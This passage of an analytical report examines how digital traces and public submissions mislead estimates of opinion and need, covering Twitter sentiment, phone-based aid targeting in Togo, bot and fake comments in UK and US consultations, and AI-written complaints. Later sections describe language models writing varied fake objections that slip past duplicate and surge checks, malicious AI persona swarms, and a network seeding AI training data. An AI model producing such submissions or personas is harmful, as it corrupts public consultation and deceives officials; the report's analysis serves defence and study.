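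Comparing unrelated topics and rival platforms can help analysts tell whether a platform has changed or people's behaviour has. New search suggestions should affect searches about mortgages and holidays as well as flu, but only on the search engine that introduced them. A flu scare should affect flu searches on every search engine. The two causes can overlap, because a new feature may change what people do. Companies also often release features gradually, which makes the resulting change in the data harder to spot. An organised campaign can look like a sudden change in behaviour.

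A change in the link between traces and what they are used to measure is the hardest to detect, because nothing in the traces looks unusual. A post on the World Bank's data blog describes this problem in models that estimate poverty from housing, possessions, education and household size. When a shock hits, a family's welfare can drop sharply while its house and schooling stay the same, so the model predicts no change in poverty. More sophisticated machine learning doesn't help, because the information is missing from the input data. Analysts can find the error only by measuring poverty again.

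Retraining can correct for a new platform feature or a changed link if there is enough benchmark data from after the change. It can't bring back people who have left the dataset or recover information that the traces no longer contain.

### Tweets and consumer confidence

Some estimates that seem to have drifted never worked. In 2010 a team of computer scientists reported that the sentiment in tweets containing the word "jobs" had followed American consumer confidence through 2008 and 2009. For each day, they divided the number of these tweets with a positive word by the number with a negative one, then averaged the ratio over 30 days. The average correlated at 0.79 with Gallup's index of economic confidence and at 0.64 with the University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment. Counting tweets costs far less than a telephone poll, so the result encouraged hopes that social media could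 replace some surveys.

In earlier work, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues had confirmed the link up to 2011 and then seen it disappear. In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, they tried to learn what had changed and, if possible, to restore the link. They first repeated the original analysis of 2008 and 2009 with a separate collection of tweets and obtained a correlation of 0.65 with the Michigan index, almost exactly the original result.

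Conrad and colleagues suspected that irrelevant tweets had drowned out the useful ones, since many people who wrote "jobs" meant Steve Jobs or the television programme Dirty Jobs. So they sorted the tweets by subject. If the tweets reflected economic opinion, those about news and politics should have followed the index most closely, but their correlation was only 0.17. The correlation was −0.23 for tweets about people's own jobs and highest, at 0.71, for job advertisements. The researchers thought it unlikely that advertisements were a real signal, with employers advertising more cheerfully when the economy improved, because the correlation changed from 0.71 to −0.24 when they used another reasonable formula for daily mood.

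The overall result was just as fragile. The original researchers had divided the number of positive tweets by the number of negative ones. When Conrad and colleagues instead subtracted the negative tweets from the positive ones and divided by the total, the correlation for all tweets fell from 0.65 to 0.00. The 2010 result with the Michigan index also relied on comparing tweets with survey answers given 50 days later, and the correlation grew stronger as the gap approached 100 days. Nobody has a good explanation for why tweets would predict survey answers three months ahead.

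The strongest evidence against drift is the year-by-year record. A decaying link should weaken over time. The correlations with the Michigan index instead jumped about:

| 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

Conrad and colleagues conclude that the original link was probably a coincidence. Two series that both rise over the same two years will correlate even if they are unrelated, and averaging over 30 days makes this more likely. The researchers therefore also counted how often mood on Twitter and consumer confidence moved in the same direction. The two moved together 47% of the time from day to day and 52% from week to week, about what chance would produce. This test is not conclusive, because both series are noisy over such short periods and noise can hide a real link. But together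 with the advertisements and the yearly figures, it leaves little reason to believe that these tweets measured confidence.

Conrad and colleagues describe another apparent success that ended abruptly, an index of tweets with phrases about losing a job, such as "fired" and "axed". From 2011 the index closely followed new claims for unemployment insurance, but in mid-2014 the two began to diverge and did not come back together. The signal may have drifted, or the earlier match may have been another coincidence that lasted longer.

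An official who receives a confidence indicator based on social media can ask for three simple checks before worrying about drift, all of which the "jobs" tweets would have failed. The supplier should show the correlation for each year separately, repeat the calculation with another sensible formula, and run it on posts that ought to be unrelated to the economy.

### Phone records and cash aid in Togo

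Estimates of need are easier to test than estimates of opinion, because researchers can visit or telephone households and measure how poor they are. Togo's government launched a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, after lockdown orders stopped many people from working. The government had no register of household incomes, and its last census was from 2011. When it expanded the programme to the 100 poorest cantons (the country's smallest administrative districts), it had enough money for 29% of the people there and needed a way to choose who would receive it.

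Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped to design the method and evaluated it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers in September 2020 and estimated each one's poverty from the answers. They then trained a model to recognise patterns of phone use that went with poverty, and used it to score other subscribers from their phone records. The government paid those with the lowest scores.

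The model missed 53% of the poorest 29%, but the other methods open to the government would have missed between 59% and 78%. The 53% figure covers only phone users, because the researchers surveyed people by phone and Novissi paid people through mobile money. In an earlier national survey, only 33% of rural women owned a mobile phone, compared with 71% of rural men.

*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of such methods, reports a similar test in Afghanistan, where the task was to identify ultra-poor households. Given a random ultra-poor household and a random household that was not ultra-poor, the phone model ranked the ultra-poor one as poorer 68% of the time. A model based on household possessions did so 73% of the time, and a model that combined phone and survey data did so 78% of the time.

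Togo's model worked as well as it did partly because it was new. The government began the expansion a month after the survey ended. To measure the effect of a delay, Aiken and colleagues trained a model on a survey from 2018–19, applied it to phone records from 2019 and compared the results with poverty in 2020. With the model and records both roughly 18 months out of date, the share of people classified correctly fell by three to four percentage points. The share of chosen recipients who were among the poorest fell by five to seven points. With fresh data that share was 47%, compared with 39% if the government had paid everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts). A year and a half of ageing would have removed most of the benefit of using phone data.

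Some of that loss may have come from differences between the surveys, since the older one was national and in person while the newer one covered only poor cantons and was done by phone. The old model was still useful, and its ranking of people had a correlation of about 0.35 with their measured poverty. The user base had also changed, with 21% of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey not on the network in 2019, so a government relying on the older records would have had no score for those people.

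Researchers in Haiti followed the same people over time. Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, used surveys from 2018 and 2021 and the phone records of 505 people who took part in both. A model trained on the first survey explained 19% of the differences in wealth in 2018, but only 13% about two years later. The researchers suggest several reasons:

- Households had changed places in the wealth ranking. Of the poorest fifth in 2018, only about 41% were still in the poorest fifth in 2021.
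- People used their phones differently during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- Some calls and texts had probably moved to apps such as WhatsApp. The phone company can then see how much data a customer uses, but not whom the customer contacts or how often.

In their abstract, the researchers describe the old model as 15–30% less accurate than one trained on new data. But in their detailed results, a model trained on the new survey and new phone records explained only 10% of the differences in wealth, while the old model explained 13%. With 505 people, the gap may be due to chance. Even so, the results don't show that retraining would have solved the problem. If conversations have moved to apps that the phone company can't observe, the records contain less information about wealth than before, and a newer model can't recover it.

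Evidence over longer periods comes from poverty scores that governments calculate from a list of household characteristics, without phone data. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock used repeated surveys of the same households in six countries to measure how these scores age. For a programme aimed at the poorest 30%, an up-to-date score missed about 37% of the people it should have reached. Each year without an update added about 1.7 percentage points to that share. Governments typically wait five to eight years between updates, by which time the programme would miss roughly 46% to 51%.

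The researchers also found that old information about households did about three times as much damage as an old formula for turning that information into a score. Replacing the information requires a new round of household visits, which costs about $31 million in a typical country, while updating the formula requires only a $1.3 million sample survey. They calculate that most programmes should still renew both every one to three years, because of the money that would otherwise go to the wrong households.

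Phone records could make this cheaper, because phone companies collect new ones every day. The formula still needs fresh survey answers, but *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026), which covers four countries, finds that about 1,000 are enough to train a reasonably accurate model.

In the same work, phone data predicted lasting poverty, such as a lack of wealth, better than temporary hardship. The researchers had only one survey from each country, so they could not test whether phone data can detect a change in someone's circumstances. A minister can therefore trust a phone-based map more for finding districts that are usually poor than for finding families that lost their income last month, which is a reason for caution in emergencies.

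### Chatbots, AI summaries and closed data

A person with a fever who once typed symptoms into a search engine can now describe them to a chatbot. The chatbot company records the question, but search counts don't include it. AI summaries at the top of search results could also lower those counts, because someone who gets an answer at once has less reason to search again. In 2012, by contrast, Google's list of possible diagnoses probably led to extra searches about flu.

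It is unclear how far this has already distorted estimates based on searches, and even the direction is hard to predict. If people take simple questions to chatbots and keep using search engines for urgent ones, searches could fall overall while becoming a better sign of real need. If younger people switch first, the remaining searches will increasingly reflect the concerns of older people. Both changes could happen at once, and an analyst who sees only the search counts could mistake either for a change in what the public needs. Governments that run their own assistants, as the UK did in its GOV.UK pilots, can at least study the questions people ask there. But a new assistant also has new users and new habits, so its records don't continue the earlier search data.

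The evidence on social media is firmer. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reported in 2026 that Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, now X, had radically altered the platform's culture and researchers' access to its data. As a result, posts from before and after the takeover are hard to compare. If posts on X have shown less support for a policy since 2022, the cause might be a change in opinion, in who uses the site or in what users feel able to write there. CREST also notes a shift from text to video, which is harder for researchers to analyse.

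AI-generated video also makes it harder to tell what a share means. CREST examined reactions to a fake video of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, that circulated in April 2025 and drew more than four million views. Its researchers read the posts of 42 accounts in the network around the video and judged that 25 believed it and 17 did not. The sample is tiny, but a simple count of shares and replies would not have distinguished the two groups.

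A platform's own changes can cause drift, and losing access to the data makes that drift harder to detect. Conrad and colleagues could test the "jobs" tweets because Topsy had kept an archive going back to 2007. Apple later bought Topsy, and the service no longer exists. CREST faults the regulators responsible for Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act for failing to secure consistent access for researchers. An agency that can't obtain the same data next year should treat this year's estimate as a single reading, because it won't be able to tell whether a later figure shows a change in the public or in the source.

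## How organised campaigns distort counts

Selection bias and drift distort estimates without anyone intending it, but some distortions are deliberate. In a coordinated campaign, one actor organises many submissions, either by recruiting real people to send them or by fabricating them. The effect of fabricated submissions on a result depends on how common they are and which view they express:

observed support = (1 − c)p + cq

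The contamination share, c, is the fraction of submissions that do not come from genuine members of the public. If support is p among genuine respondents and q among the fakes, measured support is the weighted average (1 − c)p + cq, and the error is c(q − p). For example, if 10% of submissions are fake and all of them oppose a plan that 60% of genuine respondents support, the error is 0.1 × (0 − 0.6), or minus six percentage points, so the official sees 54% support.

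Collecting more responses does not reduce the error caused by fake ones if the fakes grow in proportion. A fixed number of fakes does more damage when the consultation is small or the result is close. Suppose N genuine people respond, a share p of them (more than half) are in favour, and F fake responses all oppose. The result is a tie when the pN supporters make up half of the N + F responses, so F = (2p − 1)N. If a council receives 400 genuine responses with 55% in favour, 40 fakes produce a tie. With 80% in favour, it would take 240.

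### The UK's vaping consultation

In late 2023 the UK government asked the public about restricting vapes and ending tobacco sales to anyone born in 2009 or later. Its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses, of which the health department judged 90,835 to be the work of automated programs. The department analysed the other 27,921. In this group, 79.6% of those who answered the question on disposable vapes agreed there should be restrictions, 18% disagreed and 2.4% did not know.

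Public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the episode in an October 2026 paper in the journal *Tobacco Control*. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), they calculated that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions if the department had counted every response. The formula gives the same result. With a contamination share of 76% and practically no support among the fakes, observed support would have been 18.7%, leaving 81.3%. That remainder includes "don't know" answers, so outright opposition would have been about 80.7%. These calculations assume that all 27,921 genuine respondents answered the question, which was optional.

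An attacker could have reversed the majority with far fewer fakes. About 16,500, all opposed, would have brought support down to 50%. To make the number against equal the number in favour, leaving aside the "don't knows", would have taken about 17,200. The same arithmetic shows how good the department's filter had to be:

| Share of the 90,835 fakes missed | Fakes counted | Contamination share | Observed support |
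|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 79.6% |
| 10% | 9,084 | 25% | 60.1% |
| 18% | about 16,500 | 37% | 50.0% |
| 20% | 18,167 | 39% | 48.2% |
| All | 90,835 | 76% | 18.7% |

A filter that caught four out of five fakes would still have left supporters in the minority.

The bots were easy to spot because they were crude. The department looked for data that did not fit the path people take through its form. A form may, for instance, show a question only to people who gave a certain answer to an earlier one, so a response that answers it without that earlier answer can't have come from someone clicking through the form. Many responses were also duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a small number of IP addresses. None of the flagged responses contained written comments, all but two answered only three questions, and over 99.9% opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Even a tally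 of answers per question would have raised suspicion, because the question on disposable vapes had more than four times as many answers as most other questions.

Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification. The department refused their request for all the responses because of the cost, and refused a narrower one because it considered the metadata and demographic details exempt from disclosure. It eventually released the content of the flagged responses. Content is weaker evidence of automation than sending times and IP addresses, because real people who hear about a consultation on social media might also answer only the question they care about. Still, the majority in favour would disappear only if more than 16,500 of the discarded responses, or 18%, came from real opponents. Some fakes may also remain among the 27,921 responses the department kept, because it discarded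 only those it had "unambiguously identified" as automated.

Nobody has established who sent the bots. Maani and Gilmore write that they cannot identify the source, the intent or any commercial sponsorship from the information they received. They think the scale and uniformity suggest a coordinated campaign, and they point to the tobacco industry's record of organising mass submissions. But in the government's report, 64% of respondents who declared links to the tobacco industry supported restrictions on disposable vapes, which is a reason not to assume that tobacco companies were responsible. The consultation did not ask directly about links to the vaping industry.

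The paper does not identify the technology that produced the responses either. The Guardian attributed them to AI bots, but a short script can tick boxes without AI. AI-written text would have been harder to screen out. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes the paper as the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference in a formal public health consultation, though earlier attempts may have gone undetected.

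Even a perfect filter would have recovered only p, the level of support among people who chose to respond. Removing the bots did not correct this selection bias. People aged 35 to 54 made up 48% of the individuals who responded but 26% of the population, and people aged 75 or over made up 2% of those individuals but 9% of the population.

### Comments in other people's names

A much larger case began in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking, slowing or charging extra for particular content. The FCC received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated them and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

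Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repealing net neutrality rules, or about 50 cents per comment. The coalition hired six lead generators, marketing companies that collect potential customers' details, to recruit real people by offering prizes such as gift cards and sweepstakes entries. Instead, nearly every one of them "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to a passage of the investigation's report that Common Dreams (2021) quotes.

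Law & Crime reported that the 8.5 million comments carried the names and personal details of real people who had not agreed to send them. The attorney general's report opens with a comment supporting repeal in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* reproduces the passage.

According to Fortune (2021), internal documents showed that the broadband industry's campaign aimed to create an impression of "widespread grassroots support" and give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. James found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. But she also faulted them for ignoring warning signs, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Three of the lead generators agreed to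 pay $4.4 million, slightly more than the whole campaign had cost.

Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) points out that there were also fake comments on the other side. The attorney general traced most of them to one 19-year-old college student, who had used automated software to send more than seven million comments in favour of keeping the rules. That was nearly as many as a campaign with a budget of millions had produced.

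The total does not become more informative when fakes on opposite sides partly cancel each other out. About 82% of the comments were fake, and about 47% of the fakes favoured repeal. The full count would have shown 39% support for repeal if none of the genuine commenters had favoured it, and only 57% if all of them had. The overall split mostly reflected how many comments the lead generators and the student each produced, rather than public opinion.

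James's office had evidence not normally available to an agency reading the comments it receives. The Benton Institute's *New York Office of the Attorney General* lists tens of thousands of internal emails, planning documents, bank records and invoices, as well as hundreds of millions of data records. Checking names against a list of residents would have exposed few of the industry's comments, since most of the names belonged to real people. Asking those people whether they had written to the FCC would have been a better test.

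Similar complaints continue on a smaller scale. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes apparently fake comments to public officials that attack renewable energy and promote fossil fuels. In Ohio, some used the names of people who had not authorised them or do not exist, and regulators have done little about them.

### A counter that anyone could raise

Until September 2026, people could inflate the number of comments shown for a proposed US rule without submitting fake comments. More than 200 federal agencies use Regulations.gov, which displays a running total for each proposal. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a flaw in that total, which they had demonstrated in July. Anyone who uploaded a file with a comment could indicate on the form that the file held the views of several people or organisations,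 then enter any number from 1 to 999,999, which the site added to the total. This option was presumably meant to let a group upload many people's letters at once, but nothing checked the number against the file. When the two analysts tested this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

Reporters also repeated inflated totals, citing 500,000 comments on proposed changes to the rules for federal grants. The site's total for that proposal is 496,606, but the agency has posted only 164,654 comments, about a third of what the press reported. That is still an unusually large response.

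The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September and soon after relabelled the total to explain what it counts. It did not correct the old figures, and in October the test proposal still showed 1,037,743 submissions, of which 4,477 had been posted.

Marcum and Haddad also looked for earlier misuse by comparing the number of comments received with the number posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. Most matched closely, but a maintenance order for one model of Airbus aircraft listed 656,575 comments received and four posted. Such orders usually draw a handful of comments. They could not prove that someone had inflated the figure, but they could think of no other explanation.

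A large gap between the number of comments submitted and the number posted can also have a harmless explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. Its proposed rule on which waters federal law protects drew 121,798 submissions, and the EPA posted 2,095 comments, 47 of which represented mass campaigns. An official who sees a striking total should therefore find out how many comments the agency can produce and whether it has grouped any of them.

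The flaw changed the total without adding any opinions. An analyst who read the comments would have found the same arguments in the same proportions as before. The flaw could mislead only people who took the total as a sign of how much the public cared.

### Real people who send someone else's words

A template campaign gets members of the public to send a letter written by a charity, union or company. Because real people send them, these letters do not add to the contamination share. They can still look like fabricated comments, since both arrive as thousands of nearly identical texts.

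There is a good case for counting template letters. Sending one is much like signing a petition, and people who sign a petition usually hold the view it expresses, even though somebody else wrote it. Many people affected by a rule lack the time or expertise to write their own submission, so an agency that discards repeated texts ignores many of them and favours fluent writers. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, accept that a high count can provide "a social barometer" of support or opposition. Both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, and they warn that large totals can also hide the few comments with information that would improve a rule. They add that US law does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments.

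Published comments on the proposed rules that Marcum and Paine studied rose from an average of about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007 to 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The early figures are less reliable because agencies moved to the website gradually, but Marcum and Paine attribute the increase to a small number of proposals that attract very large, organised responses.

An organised letter campaign makes supporters of its position more likely than opponents to respond, so the share of supportive letters does not estimate public opinion, whether identical letters are counted individually or only once. Suppose an organisation persuades 10,000 members to send its letter supporting a rule, while another 1,000 people write their own letters and 700 of them oppose it. Support is 94% if every sender is counted and 30% if each distinct text is counted once. In Meng's equation, the campaign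 has increased ρ, the correlation between holding an opinion and being in the dataset.

The UK's earlier consultation on plain cigarette packaging was an extreme case. Campaigns accounted for 665,989 of the 668,433 responses, leaving 2,444 others. The result depended almost entirely on how officials treated the campaign responses.

It also matters who wrote the template. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023, *The Guardian*) reported on a study of a consultation about vaping reforms. The study found that 26% of submissions from individual e-cigarette users contained text from a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry. Those users may have agreed with every word, but the industry's arguments reached officials without the declaration of interests a company would have had to make. Officials could have mistaken them for independent accounts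 of personal experience.

An agency can deal with most of this distortion by reporting the number of senders, the organiser and the arguments separately. It would then assess each argument once, while still counting everyone who sent it. The agency can also write to a random sample of the named senders to ask whether they sent the letter. If a quarter of those who reply say they did not, probably around 25% of the campaign's letters were not sent by the people named on them, although people who don't reply may differ from those who do.

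Payment makes the distinction between genuine and fake comments less clear. If the lead generators in the net neutrality campaign had done the job they were paid for, millions of real people would have sent comments partly in the hope of a gift card. They would have consented, but their comments would have been poor evidence that they cared about internet regulation.

### Changing phone habits to qualify for money

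Individuals can also distort an estimate without fabricating anything. When a government uses phone records to choose who receives aid, as Togo did, people have a reason to change how they use their phones. If they do, their calls and texts are still real, so the contamination share is zero, but the government's rule has caused a form of drift by changing the relation between phone use and poverty.

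*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment that measured how 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya changed their phone use when they were paid to. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not what they wrote or said. In some weeks the app offered no payment, which provided a baseline. In others, it offered money for a single behaviour chosen at random, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent, up to 250. Later it offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use led it to classify them as, for example, high earners. Some participants also learned which behaviours the app used to classify them.

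People responded most when it took little effort. They sent about 25 more texts a week for each cent offered per text, but called only half a person more, on average, for each cent offered per person called during working hours. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on other people, and simple averages were easier to change than complex measures such as how much the length of calls varied.

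The researchers used these responses to build a scoring rule that accounts for manipulation. An ordinary model gives each behaviour a weight, β, based on how well it predicts the outcome when nobody is trying to influence the score. Suppose one more text raises a person's payment by β, and the cost of sending m extra texts is cm²/2, where c now measures how hard it is for that person to change the behaviour. The person gains most by sending β/c extra texts, which raises the score by β²/c. The new method predicts this shift for each behaviour and chooses the weights that will be most accurate after people have responded to them.

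Manipulation does damage because some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. If everyone found texting equally easy to change, all scores would rise by the same amount and the model could subtract it. In the experiment, someone at the 90th percentile found manipulation 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th. People who reported advanced technical skills also found it easier. With an ordinary rule, two equally poor applicants could therefore receive different scores because one is better with phones. The new method reduces the problem by giving less weight to behaviours that some people can change easily.

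When participants knew the rule, accuracy fell by 23% on average for ordinary models and by about 8% with the new method. The researchers later retitled the work *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), which fits that result better than "manipulation-proof".

The experiment is a limited guide to aid programmes. It imitated the apps that offer small loans in Kenya, with no real loan or benefit at stake, and one of the payments was for looking rich, whereas applicants for aid would want to look poor. Phone use also explained only about 2% of the differences in monthly income to begin with. A real benefit would be worth more than 1,000 shillings and might last for years, so people would have more reason and more time to learn the rule. On the other hand, the researchers had discussed with participants how to change each behaviour, an advantage many applicants would not have.

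People also respond to this incentive in real programmes, outside experiments. Björkegren and colleagues cite work by Banerjee and others, who found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, to seem less wealthy. In Colombia, Camacho and Conover found that after local officials learned the formula for deciding who qualified for benefits, manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

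Governments could keep the rule secret and retrain the model as people adapt, as many companies do. In the researchers' simulations, this approach sometimes settled slowly or not at all, because people adapted to each new rule. Secrecy also conflicts with laws that entitle people to know how an automated system reached a decision about them, and applicants may work out the rule anyway by comparing who was paid. A government that expects its rule to become known can instead test beforehand which behaviours people can easily change and give those less weight, though the rule will then be somewhat less accurate if nobody tries to game it.

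## AI-written submissions and attempts to screen them out

The UK's health department could spot the bots in its vaping consultation because they sent near-identical answers in quick bursts and left every comment box empty. An attacker with a language model could avoid these mistakes. For next to nothing per message, the model can write 10,000 objections, each in a different style and mentioning a real street or bus route, and a simple program can send them at irregular times over several weeks. A search for duplicate text or sudden surges would find little.

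Real people also use chatbots to write to governments, sometimes because they would struggle to write a formal letter themselves. Their submissions can look like fakes, which now look more genuine than they used to.

### AI personas that act together

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Science* in 2026, describes the most ambitious version of such an attack. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, work across several platforms and need little human supervision.

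Analysts usually find coordinated fake accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent, such as many accounts posting the same link within seconds of each other. AI agents with different slang, photographs and posting rhythms would not show this pattern. They could also join a local group and discuss football and school places for a year before objecting to a road charge, so that their accounts looked like those of residents.

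The article combines forecasts with evidence that language models have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies and that deepfakes appeared in several countries' election campaigns in 2024. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of rarely visited websites, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. If they do, a minister who asks a chatbot what the public thinks could get an answer based partly on invented opinion.

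Schroeder and colleagues forecast that one operator combining these tools might run thousands of personas, test millions of variations of a message and gradually change what a community regards as normal. They say these harms depend on platforms' design and incentives.

There is little evidence of large effects on real populations. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held back human operators. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the components of malicious AI swarms were emerging as of October 2026, but nobody had proved that fully autonomous swarms were in wide use. *Fractured Reality* (2026), a report by Scharfbillig,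 Lewandowsky and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, found only limited evidence that generative AI had transformed recent elections.

A fake persona distorts an estimate of public opinion based on posts as soon as an analyst counts it, even if it persuades nobody. If fake personas do change residents' minds, an accurate estimate should include that change, because it is real however it came about.

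### People who complain with a chatbot's help

The best measurements of honest AI use come from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which passes them to banks, lenders and credit reporting companies. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 687,241 complaints, using a method that estimates the overall share of AI-written text without judging each complaint separately. Before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the estimate was 1.5%, which they treat as the method's false positive rate. It rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and to 17.7% a year later. The growth may have slowed because most people who wanted to use AI already did, or because newer models write text that is harder to detect.

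AI use was slightly more common in areas where fewer people had degrees (19.9%) than elsewhere (17.4%). These are area averages, so they don't show who used the tools, but they fit the idea that chatbots help people who find formal writing difficult. AI use was higher in highly urban areas (18.2%) than elsewhere (10.9%), so the help does not reach everyone equally.

Over the same period the number of complaints rose steeply, as CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) records:

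| 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 352,400 | 994,000 | 1,657,600 | 3,187,900 | 6,635,400 |

WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* reported in May 2026 that complaints were on course to pass the record set in 2025.

AI writing can explain only part of the 2024 increase in complaints to the CFPB. If 17.7% of all complaints that year were AI-assisted, including those whose text the CFPB did not publish, that would be about 560,000 complaints. The total rose by 1.5 million from the year before, so AI would account for little more than a third of the increase even if none of those people would have complained without a chatbot. The measurements of AI use stop before the larger rise in 2025.

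Old-fashioned copying was still widespread. The fraud blogger Frank McKenna compared 3.8 million published complaint texts and reports in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers* (2026) that one in four came from just 204 letters. His summary of the same analysis, FrankonFraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, reports that 59.3% of 2025 texts matched another word for word. Two people who ask a chatbot for help rarely get identical letters, so most of these copies probably came from templates that people bought or downloaded. McKenna calls the copied complaints bogus, but someone with a real error on a credit report might use a template too.

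The CFPB lists several overlapping causes for the volume of complaints: credit repair firms, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, AI tools that act for individuals, and businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information. It concludes that it can't rely on the data to reflect consumers' actual experiences. Consumer advocates disagree. The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026) attributes the volume to deep problems in credit reporting, the subject of 88% of complaints in 2025.

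Companies' responses to the complaints give each side some support. The three big credit reporting companies closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with relief other than money, such as a corrected record, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Many people therefore seem to have had something to correct, although companies applied this category differently. But such relief rose by about 60% while credit reporting complaints roughly doubled. Across all products, the money companies paid out rose by only 12%.

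An official who used the complaints to map financial distress would face the same uncertainty. Louisiana residents filed 160,232 complaints in 2025, while residents of Minnesota, which has a larger population, filed 30,122. Credit problems may be worse in Louisiana, or credit repair firms may have more customers there. Outsiders will find it harder to investigate the cause, because the agency plans to stop publishing the complaint texts, which Liang and colleagues and McKenna both relied on. Berry (2026) reported the plan in August in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*.

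British figures are patchier. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes* summarises a November 2026 Guardian report on what some officials call "AI clog". A caseworker for a Labour MP said AI had written about half of the emails her office receives. Local government lawyers said complaints that once ran to two pages were often ten times longer, and some reached 200 pages. These are impressions from people who handle the correspondence, not measurements of AI use.

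Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak, according to another summary of the Guardian's report, 凤凰网科技's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026). Complaints to the Housing Ombudsman, which handles tenants' complaints about social landlords in England, rose much more, from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026) gives these figures as an example of growth since ChatGPT's launch. But the rise also followed the inquest into the death of Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who had lived in a mouldy flat in Rochdale. The case drew national attention to tenants' complaints, so AI is unlikely to be the only cause.

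### Agentic flooding and the meaning of volume

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) introduced the term "agentic flooding" for surges in requests that are caused by AI agents and strain a public service. The term covers ordinary chatbots as well as more autonomous systems. The researchers searched 12 countries for examples and included a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who blamed AI. They considered 2,288 services and found 84 cases in 11 countries that met all three conditions.

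Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. In 87% of the cases, AI made text easier to produce, but people still submitted it by hand. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most senders appeared to be acting in good faith, though a few cases involved organised campaigns.

Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused any of the surges. Some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers found only cases that somebody had already blamed on AI. They could also have missed cases this way, since officials notice a strangely polished letter more readily than a short form that an AI agent has filled in.

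These surges matter for estimates of public will because writing a letter used to take more effort. People write when they expect the benefit, including the satisfaction of being heard, to outweigh the effort. Suppose that 1,000 people in a town care enough about a library closure to spend an evening on a letter, and another 9,000 care enough to spend two minutes. Chatbots could increase the number of letters the council receives from 1,000 to 10,000 without changing anyone's opinion. A councillor who judged the response by earlier consultations would conclude that concern had grown tenfold.

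Length and polish become less informative in the same way. The clearest evidence comes from a study of hiring by Cui, Dias and Ye. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* ranks it among the best demonstrations of this effect. The study covered five million cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website for contract work. Applicants who used AI were 51% more likely to hear back from an employer, but the correlation between how well a letter was tailored to the job and whether the applicant heard back fell by 51%. Employers gave more weight to applicants' previous work. An agency could similarly look for things that a chatbot can't supply, such as a case number that staff can check or attendance at a public meeting.

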